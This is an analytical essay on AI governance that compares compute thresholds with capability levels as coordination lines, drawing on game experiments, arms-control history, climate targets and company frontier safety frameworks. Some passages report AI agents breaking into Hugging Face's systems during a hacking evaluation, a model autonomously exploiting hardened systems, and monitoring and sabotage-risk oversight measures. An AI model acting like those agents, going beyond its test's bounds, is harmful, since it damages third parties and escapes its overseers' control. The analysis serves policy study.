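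| Threshold | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Average pool | Groups that removed all risk | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Up to €15.05, if it completes the 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 117 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 113 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 77 | None | 18% |

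Cooperation collapsed when the range widened from 10 chips to 20. With a range of 145 to 155, even the six groups that did not eliminate the risk had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. With a range of 140 to 160, no group reached 140.

These two versions also test focal points. When the threshold was between 140 and 160, the players had an excellent one, because 16 chips each came to exactly 160 and removed all the risk. Of the 100 players, 69 proposed a total of 160 and 64 pledged 16 chips, but only 33 bought 16. When the threshold was between 145 and 155, no equal division came to exactly 155, so some players had to buy more than others or the group had to overshoot. Those groups still did much better. An obvious number helped people agree on a plan, but most of them kept to it only when doing so was also in their interest.

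Real negotiators meet repeatedly and learn more as they go. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports on a game with six players and ten rounds. The threshold was a random amount between $0 and $240, and halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that it lay within a narrower range. A range of $108 to $132 improved cooperation, though not reliably, while a range of $84 to $156 was still too wide to help.

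Another experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, found that uncertainty did the most harm when players didn't know how likely each possible threshold was. AI is probably closer to this case, since nobody has a well-founded probability for the amount of compute at which models become dangerous.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020) ran a fishing game with 256 Colombian fishers, who on average kept cooperating when they faced thresholds. People who depend on a shared resource and know their neighbours may cooperate better than anonymous students who play once. Governments and AI companies also deal with one another repeatedly, but they have more to gain by cheating than students with €11 each.

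### Natural thresholds and legal ones

Players in these games who miss the threshold by even one chip lose €15, whether or not anybody notices or wants to punish them. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writes of such cases that "nature herself enforces an agreement". Crossing a compute threshold causes no such automatic loss. If there is a point at which danger rises sharply, putting a number in a statute doesn't show where it is. The success of groups with a known threshold is therefore little evidence of how a compute limit would work, unless crossing the limit brings a penalty.

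One advantage of a penalty over a natural cliff is that it falls only on the company that crosses the line. In the chip game, one selfish player could ruin a group of ten, but a company that expects a large enough penalty will stop even if its rivals don't.

But if a regulator can measure compute only roughly, the expected penalty can again rise gradually rather than jump at the limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that exceeding 10^26 operations brings a fine of $100 million. If the regulator measures compute exactly, a developer that goes just over the limit pays the full $100 million. If its estimates are poor, the chance of a fine might rise steadily from zero at 0.5 × 10^26 operations to certainty at 1.5 × 10^26. Each extra 10^25 operations within that range then adds only $10 million to the expected fine, and a developer that gains more than that from them will keep adding compute.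 Although everyone knows the legal limit, the developer faces much the same choice as a player who didn't know the threshold.

The chip game had a penalty built in, but no authority can fine a government in this way, so governments have to create the penalty by agreement. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that did not join. If the restrictions cost a country more than it saves by staying out, it will want to join, provided it expects the others to join too.

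### Poison gas in the Second World War

The armies fighting in Europe from 1939 to 1945 had poison gas and didn't use it on the battlefield, though they used almost every other weapon they had. Schelling (1980), in a later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, treats this as a largely tacit agreement and considers alternatives the two sides might have reached, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only for defence or only after a warning. Some of these limits would have made sense, but each side would have had to guess which one the other had in mind, while "no gas" needed no explanation. Schelling concludes that tacit agreements need terms that differ in kind from the alternatives, not just in degree.

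An earlier attempt at a partial ban supports him. In 1899 several governments, including Germany's, renounced projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders, which weren't projectiles. Both sides then used gas for the rest of the First World War, causing nearly 1.3 million military casualties.

Schelling's argument explains which limit the two sides could find, but they also needed a reason to keep to it, and the usual explanation is fear of retaliation. Schelling took this view in a later book, *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes at length. All the European participants had signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol against chemical weapons, but he thought it only gave them an agreement they could choose to keep under threat of retaliation.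 Trench Art's newsletter article *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn’t Happen* describes how Otto Ambros, a chemist close to the Nazi leadership, exaggerated to Hitler how devastating an Allied counterattack would be.

The best evidence that the threat of retaliation deterred the use of gas comes from wars in which one side couldn't retaliate. Italy had accepted the Geneva Protocol but used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. Trench Art adds that Egypt used gas in the 1960s against royalist forces in Yemen, who had none, but that no one used it in the 1973 war with Israel, a nuclear power. The rule "no gas" was as simple in Yemen as in Europe, so simplicity alone wasn't enough to make countries follow it.

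Another explanation is that gas wasn't very useful. Soldiers carried masks by 1939, the wind could blow a cloud back, and an advancing army might have to cross ground it had contaminated. This can't be the full explanation, because governments went on making gas and used it against people who had no protection. But it helps explain why the threat of retaliation was enough, since neither side expected to gain much by breaking the limit.

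### Nuclear weapons since 1945

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Schelling explains this line the same way he explains the one against gas. In a passage quoted by Isegoria, he imagines two enemies trying to settle on a limited number of nuclear weapons: "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" Limits on targets would be just as hard to keep, because once an army had bombed one bridge, another would seem nearly as important.

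He also stresses precedent. The United States fought in Korea without using its nuclear weapons, and by 1964 President Johnson could point to 19 years in which nobody had used one. Schelling thought those years of non-use were part of the reason for continued restraint. If an American government had wanted to be able to use nuclear weapons freely later, it would have had a strong case for using them in Korea even without a military need, to stop people from seeing them as a separate class of weapon. By the same reasoning, a company that dislikes a new compute limit has a reason to challenge it early, before everyone gets used to it.

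The political scientist Nina Tannenwald puts more weight on morality. In her account, a nuclear taboo developed after 1945, and leaders came to see using nuclear weapons as wrong, not just risky. Her strongest cases are American wars against opponents without nuclear weapons, such as North Vietnam and Iraq in 1991. Simple deterrence explains American restraint in those wars much less well than it explains restraint towards the Soviet Union.

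Defenders of the deterrence account can answer that North Vietnam had powerful allies and that the United States could defeat Iraq's army without nuclear weapons. Leaders may also have kept up the tradition out of self-interest, worrying that using a nuclear weapon would encourage others to do the same later. These explanations are hard to separate because they mostly predict the same behaviour. Fear of retaliation probably explains most of the restraint between nuclear powers, but the wars against weaker countries suggest that a line can eventually restrain countries somewhat even without that fear. For gas, wars against weaker countries suggest instead that restraint depended on fear of retaliation.

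The line between nuclear and conventional weapons does not seem to depend on the size of the explosion. Schelling raised the puzzle of why equal explosions should be treated differently and answered, "Everybody knows the difference." In the early 1960s the United States deployed the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon with a yield of roughly 10 to 20 tons of TNT. The largest conventional bomb it has since dropped in war, in Afghanistan in 2017, had a yield of about 11 tons. Using a nuclear weapon of similar yield instead would have broken a tradition of nonuse that then went back more than 70 years.

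Small nuclear weapons may still weaken the line against nuclear use, because a leader might hope that an enemy would treat a very small explosion as an exception. If the enemy did, the two sides would again have to argue about how small is small enough. Schelling thought a tacit limit on the size of atomic weapons in Korea would have been much harder to stabilize than the limit of using none. Compute thresholds have the same problem of where to set the limit from the start, since they limit only size.

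Explicit agreements can do more. Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* that negotiators with enough time and legal help could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, a round number with no physical significance. Both said they would observe the limit from 1976. Each side had to estimate the size of the other's tests from seismic waves, and in the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, while some seismologists blamed errors in the estimates. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after the two governments agreed on better ways to measure explosions. It is an encouraging precedent for a numerical limit between rivals, but it shows how much work verification can take. The 150-kiloton limit was easier to keep fixed than the American limits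 on computer exports, which officials raised repeatedly as chips got faster.

### The 2 °C climate target

Climate negotiators first agreed on a number for dangerous warming in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, according to Barrett and Dannenberg (2013). The accord attributed the limit of 2 °C to "the scientific view". Hurlstone and colleagues say there is no scientific view that danger begins at that point, although scientists agree that dangerous thresholds exist. The number goes back to the 1970s, when the economist William Nordhaus suggested that warming of 2 or 3 °C would take the climate outside its range over the last several hundred thousand years. European ministers adopted 2 °C as a goal in 1996.

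The target worked well as a shared reference, but it had much less effect on what governments did. Governments with very different interests accepted it, and the 2015 Paris Agreement made it part of a treaty. Yet Barrett and Dannenberg wrote in 2012 that the Copenhagen pledges virtually guaranteed that the world would miss the target, and global carbon dioxide emissions were higher in 2024 than in 2009.

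The chip game produced a similar pattern. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, the group needed 200 to be safe. On average, players proposed 166, pledged a total of 158 and bought 77. According to Climate Central, Barrett thinks that countries will do too little unless uncertainty about the threshold falls to nearly zero, and that this can't happen. The 2014 results are slightly more hopeful, because groups coped with a narrow range, but climate scientists are far from narrowing the climate threshold that much.

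The 2 °C target also had two weaknesses that the chip game didn't. It didn't set how much each country should cut, whereas the game's 150 chips divide evenly into 15 per player. And no single country crosses 2 °C, so each can blame the others. A compute threshold is better in both respects, because it applies to each developer separately and inspectors could in principle find out who has crossed it.

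Negotiators began discussing a stricter limit of 1.5 °C at Cancun in 2010, only a year after Copenhagen. In the Paris Agreement, governments then promised to keep warming "well below" 2 °C and to make efforts to stay within 1.5 °C. The lower limit suited countries that expected serious harm below 2 °C, but it also left governments with two official targets to choose from. In 2024, average warming for a calendar year passed 1.5 °C for the first time. That didn't formally break the target, which concerns the long-term average, and no government faced a penalty.

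Emissions might have been higher without the 2 °C target, though its effect is hard to separate from that of cheaper solar and wind power. Hurlstone and colleagues report earlier evidence that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold.

### What made some lines hold

| Line | Can others tell who broke it? | Is it a difference in kind? | What does breaking it cost? | Result |
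|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gas in Europe, 1939–45 | Yes, almost at once | Yes | Retaliation with gas | Held |
| No gas in Yemen, 1960s | Yes | Yes | No reply in kind | Egypt broke it |
| No nuclear weapons in war | Yes, almost at once | Yes | Retaliation from a nuclear power, condemnation from others | Held since 1945 |
| 150-kiloton limit on tests | Roughly, from seismic waves | No | The other side may test larger weapons too | Largely held, with disputes |
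| 2 °C of warming | No single country breaks it | No | No penalty for any one country | Widely cited, with a weak effect on conduct |

A handful of cases can't show how much each feature matters, especially since governments chose these lines and probably avoided ones they expected to break. The two gas cases make the most useful comparison because the line was the same but the victim's ability to retaliate differed. They suggest that retaliation matters more than a clear difference in kind. The limit on nuclear tests suggests that rivals can do without such a difference if they negotiate openly and can measure well enough.

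A compute threshold will never separate two different kinds of thing, so it depends more on measurement and penalties than a line that does. Within one country, the government can send inspectors and impose fines. Between countries, a threshold of 10^26 operations currently resembles the 2 °C climate target much more than the ban on poison gas. A government that let its companies ignore the threshold would face no agreed penalty, and other governments might not be able to prove that it had done so.

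## Capability levels as shared lines

Any compute threshold separates a large training run from a slightly smaller one, while a capability level can come closer to marking a difference in kind, such as the one between a model that helps a hacker and a model that breaks into well-defended systems by itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two such levels, "High" for abilities that significantly increase an existing danger and "Critical" for abilities that could bring a new kind of danger. If every company used the same levels and could tell when the others reached them, these might be better shared lines than 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

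### From a written definition to a safeguard

OpenAI gets from a danger to a safeguard in five steps:

1. It chooses which dangers to track, currently in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The harm has to be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
2. It writes definitions of High and Critical for each area.
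3. Testers run automated tests for which OpenAI has fixed warning scores in advance. They use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would try to do the same.
4. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results with any other evidence and judges whether the model has reached the level. It can also ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial.
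5. If the model is at High, OpenAI needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. At Critical it also needs them during development, which must halt until the company has specified what would be good enough.

OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and a committee of its board oversees them. The warning score in the third step is a rule in Kaplow's sense, but the fourth step makes the whole test a standard, because a high score doesn't determine the final decision.

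Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "Critical Capability Levels". Each is the smallest set of abilities that a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. Because the company tests models only at intervals, it sets an alert threshold below each level, so that a model should trigger a warning before reaching the level itself. After a warning, experts judge how close the model is to the level. If they decide it is still far away, the company may move the alert threshold.

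Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has capability thresholds but no fixed tests for them. Under the policy, a developer whose model crosses a threshold should make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether the company's own assessment is adequate. The company acknowledges that this flexibility creates a problem, because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

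European regulators haven't supplied a common definition either. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories that develop the largest models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But each developer defines its own "systemic risk tiers", mainly by what a model can do, whereas the EU's compute threshold is the same for all of them.

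### Biology at three companies

The three companies' lines for biological weapons look similar at first.

| | Lower line | Higher line |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Lets a well-funded team develop a new weapon, with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse, that would otherwise take one of a few hundred leading specialists |
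| OpenAI | High: gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological agent from start to finish without human help |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked: helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | Critical: helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

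The most misleading difference is that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both use the name "Critical", but for different levels of danger. Google DeepMind's Critical level covers severe harm by people with modest resources, so it is closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical. If Google announced that a model had reached a Critical level in biology, a reader who knew only OpenAI's terms would think the model was much more dangerous than Google meant.

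Even where two companies' lines are close together, a model can cross one and not the other. OpenAI would rate a model Critical if it could operate a robotic laboratory and produce a known, regulated pathogen without human help. At Anthropic, the same model would cross only the lower line, because the higher one covers new weapons.

The companies also measure help against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic, for its higher line, suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best models of 2023. If those models already gave specialists some useful help, a new model has to add more to cross that line.

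The consequences of crossing a line also differ by company. OpenAI would need safeguards against misuse of a Critical model while still developing it. Google DeepMind requires such safeguards only before releasing a model outside the company. Anthropic plans to extend the protections it already uses for the lower line to a wider range of uses. It recommends stronger protections for the industry as a whole, including security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale by the research organisation RAND.

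The companies differ even more on cybersecurity. OpenAI has two levels and Google DeepMind has one, while Anthropic's table of thresholds has none. If OpenAI and Anthropic built models that were equally good at hacking, OpenAI might have to classify its model as Critical under its policy, while Anthropic's policy would have no matching threshold.

Companies agree more on the general approach. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of 12 companies' policies, found that most describe dangerous capability thresholds and all 12 cover accountability and policy updates. Only seven cover how to bring out a model's full abilities in testing. This is a serious gap, because a test that misses some of those abilities can place a dangerous model below any threshold. Companies have agreed to have capability levels without agreeing where to set them, much as governments agreed to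 count operations before they agreed on a number.

### How companies have called crossings

| Date | Model | The developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity, as a precaution |
| August 7, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity not ruled out |
| September 1, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity |
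| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Past Anthropic's lower biological line (CB-1), short of the higher one (CB-2) |
| November 5, 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical in cybersecurity |

The first two judgements are precautionary classifications, in which a developer treats a model as having reached a level because it can't rule that out. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer for its user, could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for the High level.

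This makes sense when safeguards are cheap compared with the possible harm. Let p be the chance that the model has reached the level, H the expected harm from releasing such a model without safeguards, and C the cost of the safeguards. Precaution is worthwhile when

p × H > C

Suppose, for illustration, that H is $10 billion and C is $100 million. The developer should apply the safeguards if there is more than a 1% chance that the model has reached the level. If the safeguards would delay a company's main product and cost it $2 billion, the chance would have to be above 20%. Two sensible companies with identical models and test results could therefore classify the models differently. Precaution makes a release safer, but it makes the announcement harder for rivals to interpret, because "High" can mean either that a model has the ability or only that it might.

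Astra went through both stages in less than a month. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the evening of August 6 that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and told the public the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

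These measures took substantial computing power and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. The company also paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. The pause was partly a response to a break-in in July, when agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but the break-in makes it hard to tell how much of the pause was due to the capability level.

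OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the final judgement. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known flaws. The model might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. All were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous model, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also took over a computer when a well-defended browser opened a single file, and it gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

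This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but deciding whether it meets the definition still takes judgement. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The examples in the post cover one or two browsers and one operating system, and experts led some of the work. OpenAI may well have had more evidence, but a rival with only the post couldn't have worked out how many systems OpenAI counts as "many".

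OpenAI's rules also left room for interpretation about what should happen when the company could not rule out that a model had reached a capability level. OpenAI had applied all the requirements for High models to ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex on that basis. A Critical model requires a halt in development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But in August, when Astra was only possibly Critical, OpenAI paused part of the work and continued the rest under tighter controls.

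Anthropic's judgement on Claude Opus 5.5 was partly that the model had not reached CB-2. Showing that a model has not reached a capability level is harder than showing that it has. To fall short of CB-2, the model must be unable to replace a kind of expertise that only a few hundred people have, and nobody can safely settle the question by asking a team to build the weapon.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported similar trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That replaced the difficult question of whether a model had crossed the threshold with a simpler comparison between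 two models, although only Anthropic could fully test both.

### What rivals can see

Of the five conditions for a focal point, capability levels do best on simplicity and publicity. "Critical" is easier to remember than 10^26, and OpenAI's announcements about Astra made headlines. The levels do badly on uniqueness, because each company has its own. They do worst on observability, because the developer writes the definition, runs the test and interprets the result. Outsiders usually can't repeat the test, since they don't have the version of the model that rarely refuses requests. Astra's published hacking scores, for example, came from a configuration that ordinary users can't get.

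An announcement that a model has crossed a line is fairly believable, because it brings the developer extra costs and delays. But it can also serve as advertising, especially for a product like GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI built to find and exploit security flaws. Rivals learn much less from silence. A company that announces nothing may have a harmless model, but it may also have tested carelessly, interpreted the definition in its own favor or never set a line for that danger.

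This is a practical problem because the companies' policies depend partly on what their rivals do. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a model able to automate AI research can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match their precautions and to delay its own work until it has matched them. As in a stag hunt, it promises to cooperate if everyone else does. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether this condition is met.

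OpenAI has a similar provision that works in the other direction, allowing it to lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It would have to say so publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind also considers how well other companies protect similar models. If companies can't reliably observe one another, promises to match good behaviour may never take effect, and it may be hard to disprove rumours that a company has behaved badly.

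### Could outsiders make a crossing visible?

Independent evaluators and auditors might solve this problem by running the tests and checking the records. They wouldn't have to catch every crossing. In the earlier repeated game, a developer that gave each round 80% of the weight of the one before would keep to a limit if it expected at least a 25% chance of detection. If evaluators tested half of all new models and recognized 60% of the crossings among them, the chance would be 30%, slightly above that minimum.

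The best evidence from 2026 that outsiders can confirm a dangerous ability comes from software maintainers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. OpenAI also reported 304 critical flaws to the maintainers of the Linux operating system and proposed fixes. Mozilla has no reason to favor OpenAI, and anyone can check whether it releases fixes. But the fixes show only what people and the model achieved together, while OpenAI's definition covers what a model can do without people. There is no comparable evidence in biology, because nobody could responsibly publish a list of working pathogens.

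Formal outside review is less developed. Anthropic publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months. It must submit a report to an external reviewer if the report both covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be past its automated-research threshold and omits from its public version information that an outside researcher would need. Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether each condition holds, so the company must recognize that a model has crossed the threshold before this requirement applies. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, has also been able to demand a review, which makes this weakness less serious.

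The terms of such a review are quite good. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see nearly everything, and they may publish their disagreements. Anthropic calls it an experiment because no organisation has an established way of running one. About once a year, a separate review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

OpenAI said in August that government agencies and AI safety organisations would test Astra. When it declared the model Critical in September, it relied on self-reported benchmark scores and expert assessments, and its post named no outside body that had confirmed the level. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review at each stage from research to public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of its parent foundation's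 board may oversee them. Google DeepMind's policy still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

The reply is right about what outsiders could do, but companies had put little of it into practice by late 2026. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would go further, because the government would receive their findings directly. Coordination would benefit most if one evaluator tested every company's models against a single definition, which would make the line unique and observable. This would help most with claims that a model has not reached a level, which outsiders currently have the least reason to trust.

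### Too late after training

Even a perfect evaluator can't test a model until it exists. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks this is a decisive reason for an international agreement to limit compute rather than capability. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that limits on capability would be ideal, but that by the time tests show a model is dangerous, people might be unable to contain it.

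MIRI's proposed agreement would halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until it can be done safely. The thresholds are much lower than those in current laws:

| Activity | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Declared and approved in advance, then monitored; an international body could pause it |

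People could keep using models from before the agreement, however large, and the parties could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 training run costs around $1 million. DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model that MIRI describes as near the frontier, used about four times as much compute as such a run. If leading models use about 10^27 operations, as Sacks estimated, the ban would begin at one-thousandth of that amount.

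MIRI says "nobody knows" how high a compute threshold would be too high. As with hacking, it is hard to predict from training compute whether a model could do AI research by itself. Such forecasts also assume that training methods and data stay the same, so the agreement would restrict research on better methods too. Even with those restrictions, MIRI says, the parties would be gambling that 10^24 operations can't produce superintelligence. MIRI is open to negotiators changing its exact numbers.

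MIRI argues for a low number by analogy with a driver in fog, who should brake hard if he knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead. The analogy works well if going over the cliff is far worse than arriving late, but MIRI accepts that a limit set too low would give up a great deal of useful technology. In the chip game, too, the safe response to an uncertain threshold was obvious, and most groups didn't choose it. Governments that disagree about whether a dangerous threshold exists will be harder to persuade than the students in that game, who had read that there was one.

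Companies can answer part of MIRI's objection by testing models before training ends and leaving a margin for error. OpenAI's framework allows for tests during development, and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds serve a similar purpose. Anthropic used to aim for a sixfold margin in effective compute between the models it had tested and a dangerous capability. Effective compute also counts improvements in training methods. Anthropic dropped that number in 2024 because the science of testing wasn't advanced enough to predict the right margin with confidence. This supports MIRI's view that developers can't reliably tell how close they are to a dangerous capability.

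The Hugging Face break-in is stronger evidence for MIRI, because the models did the damage during a test of their hacking ability, which shows that testing a finished model is not always safe. But OpenAI contained the agents and changed its procedures, the kind of recovery MIRI fears would be impossible with a much more capable system. For dangers that a company can detect and reverse, a capability level is more precise and less wasteful than a compute threshold. MIRI's argument is most convincing for irreversible dangers, where even a modest chance that the first test would come too late is enough to support it.

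A low limit is also harder to police. MIRI would monitor groups of chips as small as 16 H100s, but admits that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find them all. It calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 operations if they always ran at full speed. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, they would take about five years. A single hidden group of that size is therefore not a great worry, but somebody could hide several hundred chips much more easily than the thousands needed for 10^26.

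### A threshold for automated AI research

MIRI worries more about AI systems' ability to do AI research than about most of their other abilities, partly because restrictions on research would be much harder to verify if such systems were widely available. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed a milder response to the same danger. It made the proposal in reply to an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" the development of the most advanced AI.

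*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes a way for governments to pace AI development if that becomes necessary. Governments would first specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, they would give AI companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing models. The proposal wouldn't require all development to stop, which should make it easier for companies to accept. Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm, but they think it will be impossible unless governments prepare in advance.

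Agreeing early also helps because, while no company has crossed the threshold, each has less reason to argue for a definition that spares its own model. This advantage is already shrinking, since a few leading companies can guess that they will cross it first.

The three companies have already tried to write such a threshold, and their versions are far apart.

| | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
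|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | AI progress doubles, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further |
| OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A new generation of models takes one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | A model could do the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost | AI progress becomes "substantially" faster than in the past |

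Anthropic's line for speed is a doubling of the rate of progress and OpenAI's is roughly a fivefold increase, so a company whose progress tripled for several months could be past the first but not the second. Models that could replace the company's researchers at three times the cost would meet Anthropic's line but would probably be too expensive to meet Google DeepMind's. In Anthropic's example of doubling, compute and training methods normally improve by a factor of three each per year, or nine together. Fitting two such years into one gives a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Fitting five into one, as at OpenAI's line, would give a factor of about 59,000.

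Choosing a number wouldn't remove all the difficulty. Suppose AI does most of a company's research, but progress stays steady because new chips are scarce. Anthropic decided in July that this wouldn't count as crossing its line, which concerns the speed of progress. A government that mainly feared losing human control over research might well decide that it should count. Anthropic says the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize", even though its staff have far better information than any regulator.

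Outsiders would find this threshold even harder to observe than a hacking ability, because it concerns what happens inside a company, perhaps with models the public has never seen. Google DeepMind expects to use records of its own progress, as well as tests of its models, to judge whether it is near the line. Fist and colleagues therefore begin with disclosure. They want companies to share information about how much of their research they have automated, and Congress to require transparency about how companies manage the risks. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports on the risks of models used inside a company, and reports of serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would cover an internal model that shows, without prompting, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research.

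With that information, a regulator could probably recognize a very large change, such as a company's models taking over most of its researchers' work. Checking whether the company had then moved its resources as the plan intends would be harder. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful, so a company could describe much of its ordinary work as safety research.

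## Why a fixed compute line stops tracking capability

An inspector with a developer's records can check whether a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is much easier than deciding whether AI has doubled the pace of research. But a fixed compute threshold stops tracking capability as models change. Regulators have a reason to raise it because developers train ever larger models, so it covers more of them each year, including many far behind the leaders. They also have a reason to lower it, because developers learn to get the same ability from less compute, and a model as dangerous as the ones the threshold was meant to catch can fall below it.

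The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the training compute of the largest models at about fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 set in October 2023 would have to rise to 1.25 × 10^28 after three years to keep its place relative to the largest models. If developers needed only a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability, the threshold would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^24 over the same period to keep covering every model as capable as a 10^26 model of 2023. The first figure is more than 3,000 times the second, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes.

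### More models above the line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They worked in four steps:

1. They projected the total compute that the world would use for AI. One source implied growth of 6.3-fold a year and another 3.4-fold. They gave the second three times as much weight, which came to about 4.1-fold.
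2. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go into running models, research experiments and other uses.
3. They drew the largest model's share of each year's training compute at random, mostly from between 5% and 50%.
4. They divided the training compute among larger and smaller models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of it.

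For 1,000 runs of the calculation, the table shows the median number of models above each threshold at the end of the year and the range that contained 90% of the results.

| End of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

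Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every real count fell within the predicted range. This is a weaker test than forecasting unseen years, because they built the model using data from those same years. The forecast also isn't a count of regulated models. European law wouldn't apply to a model sold only in China, for instance, but it might apply to companies that modify another company's large model.

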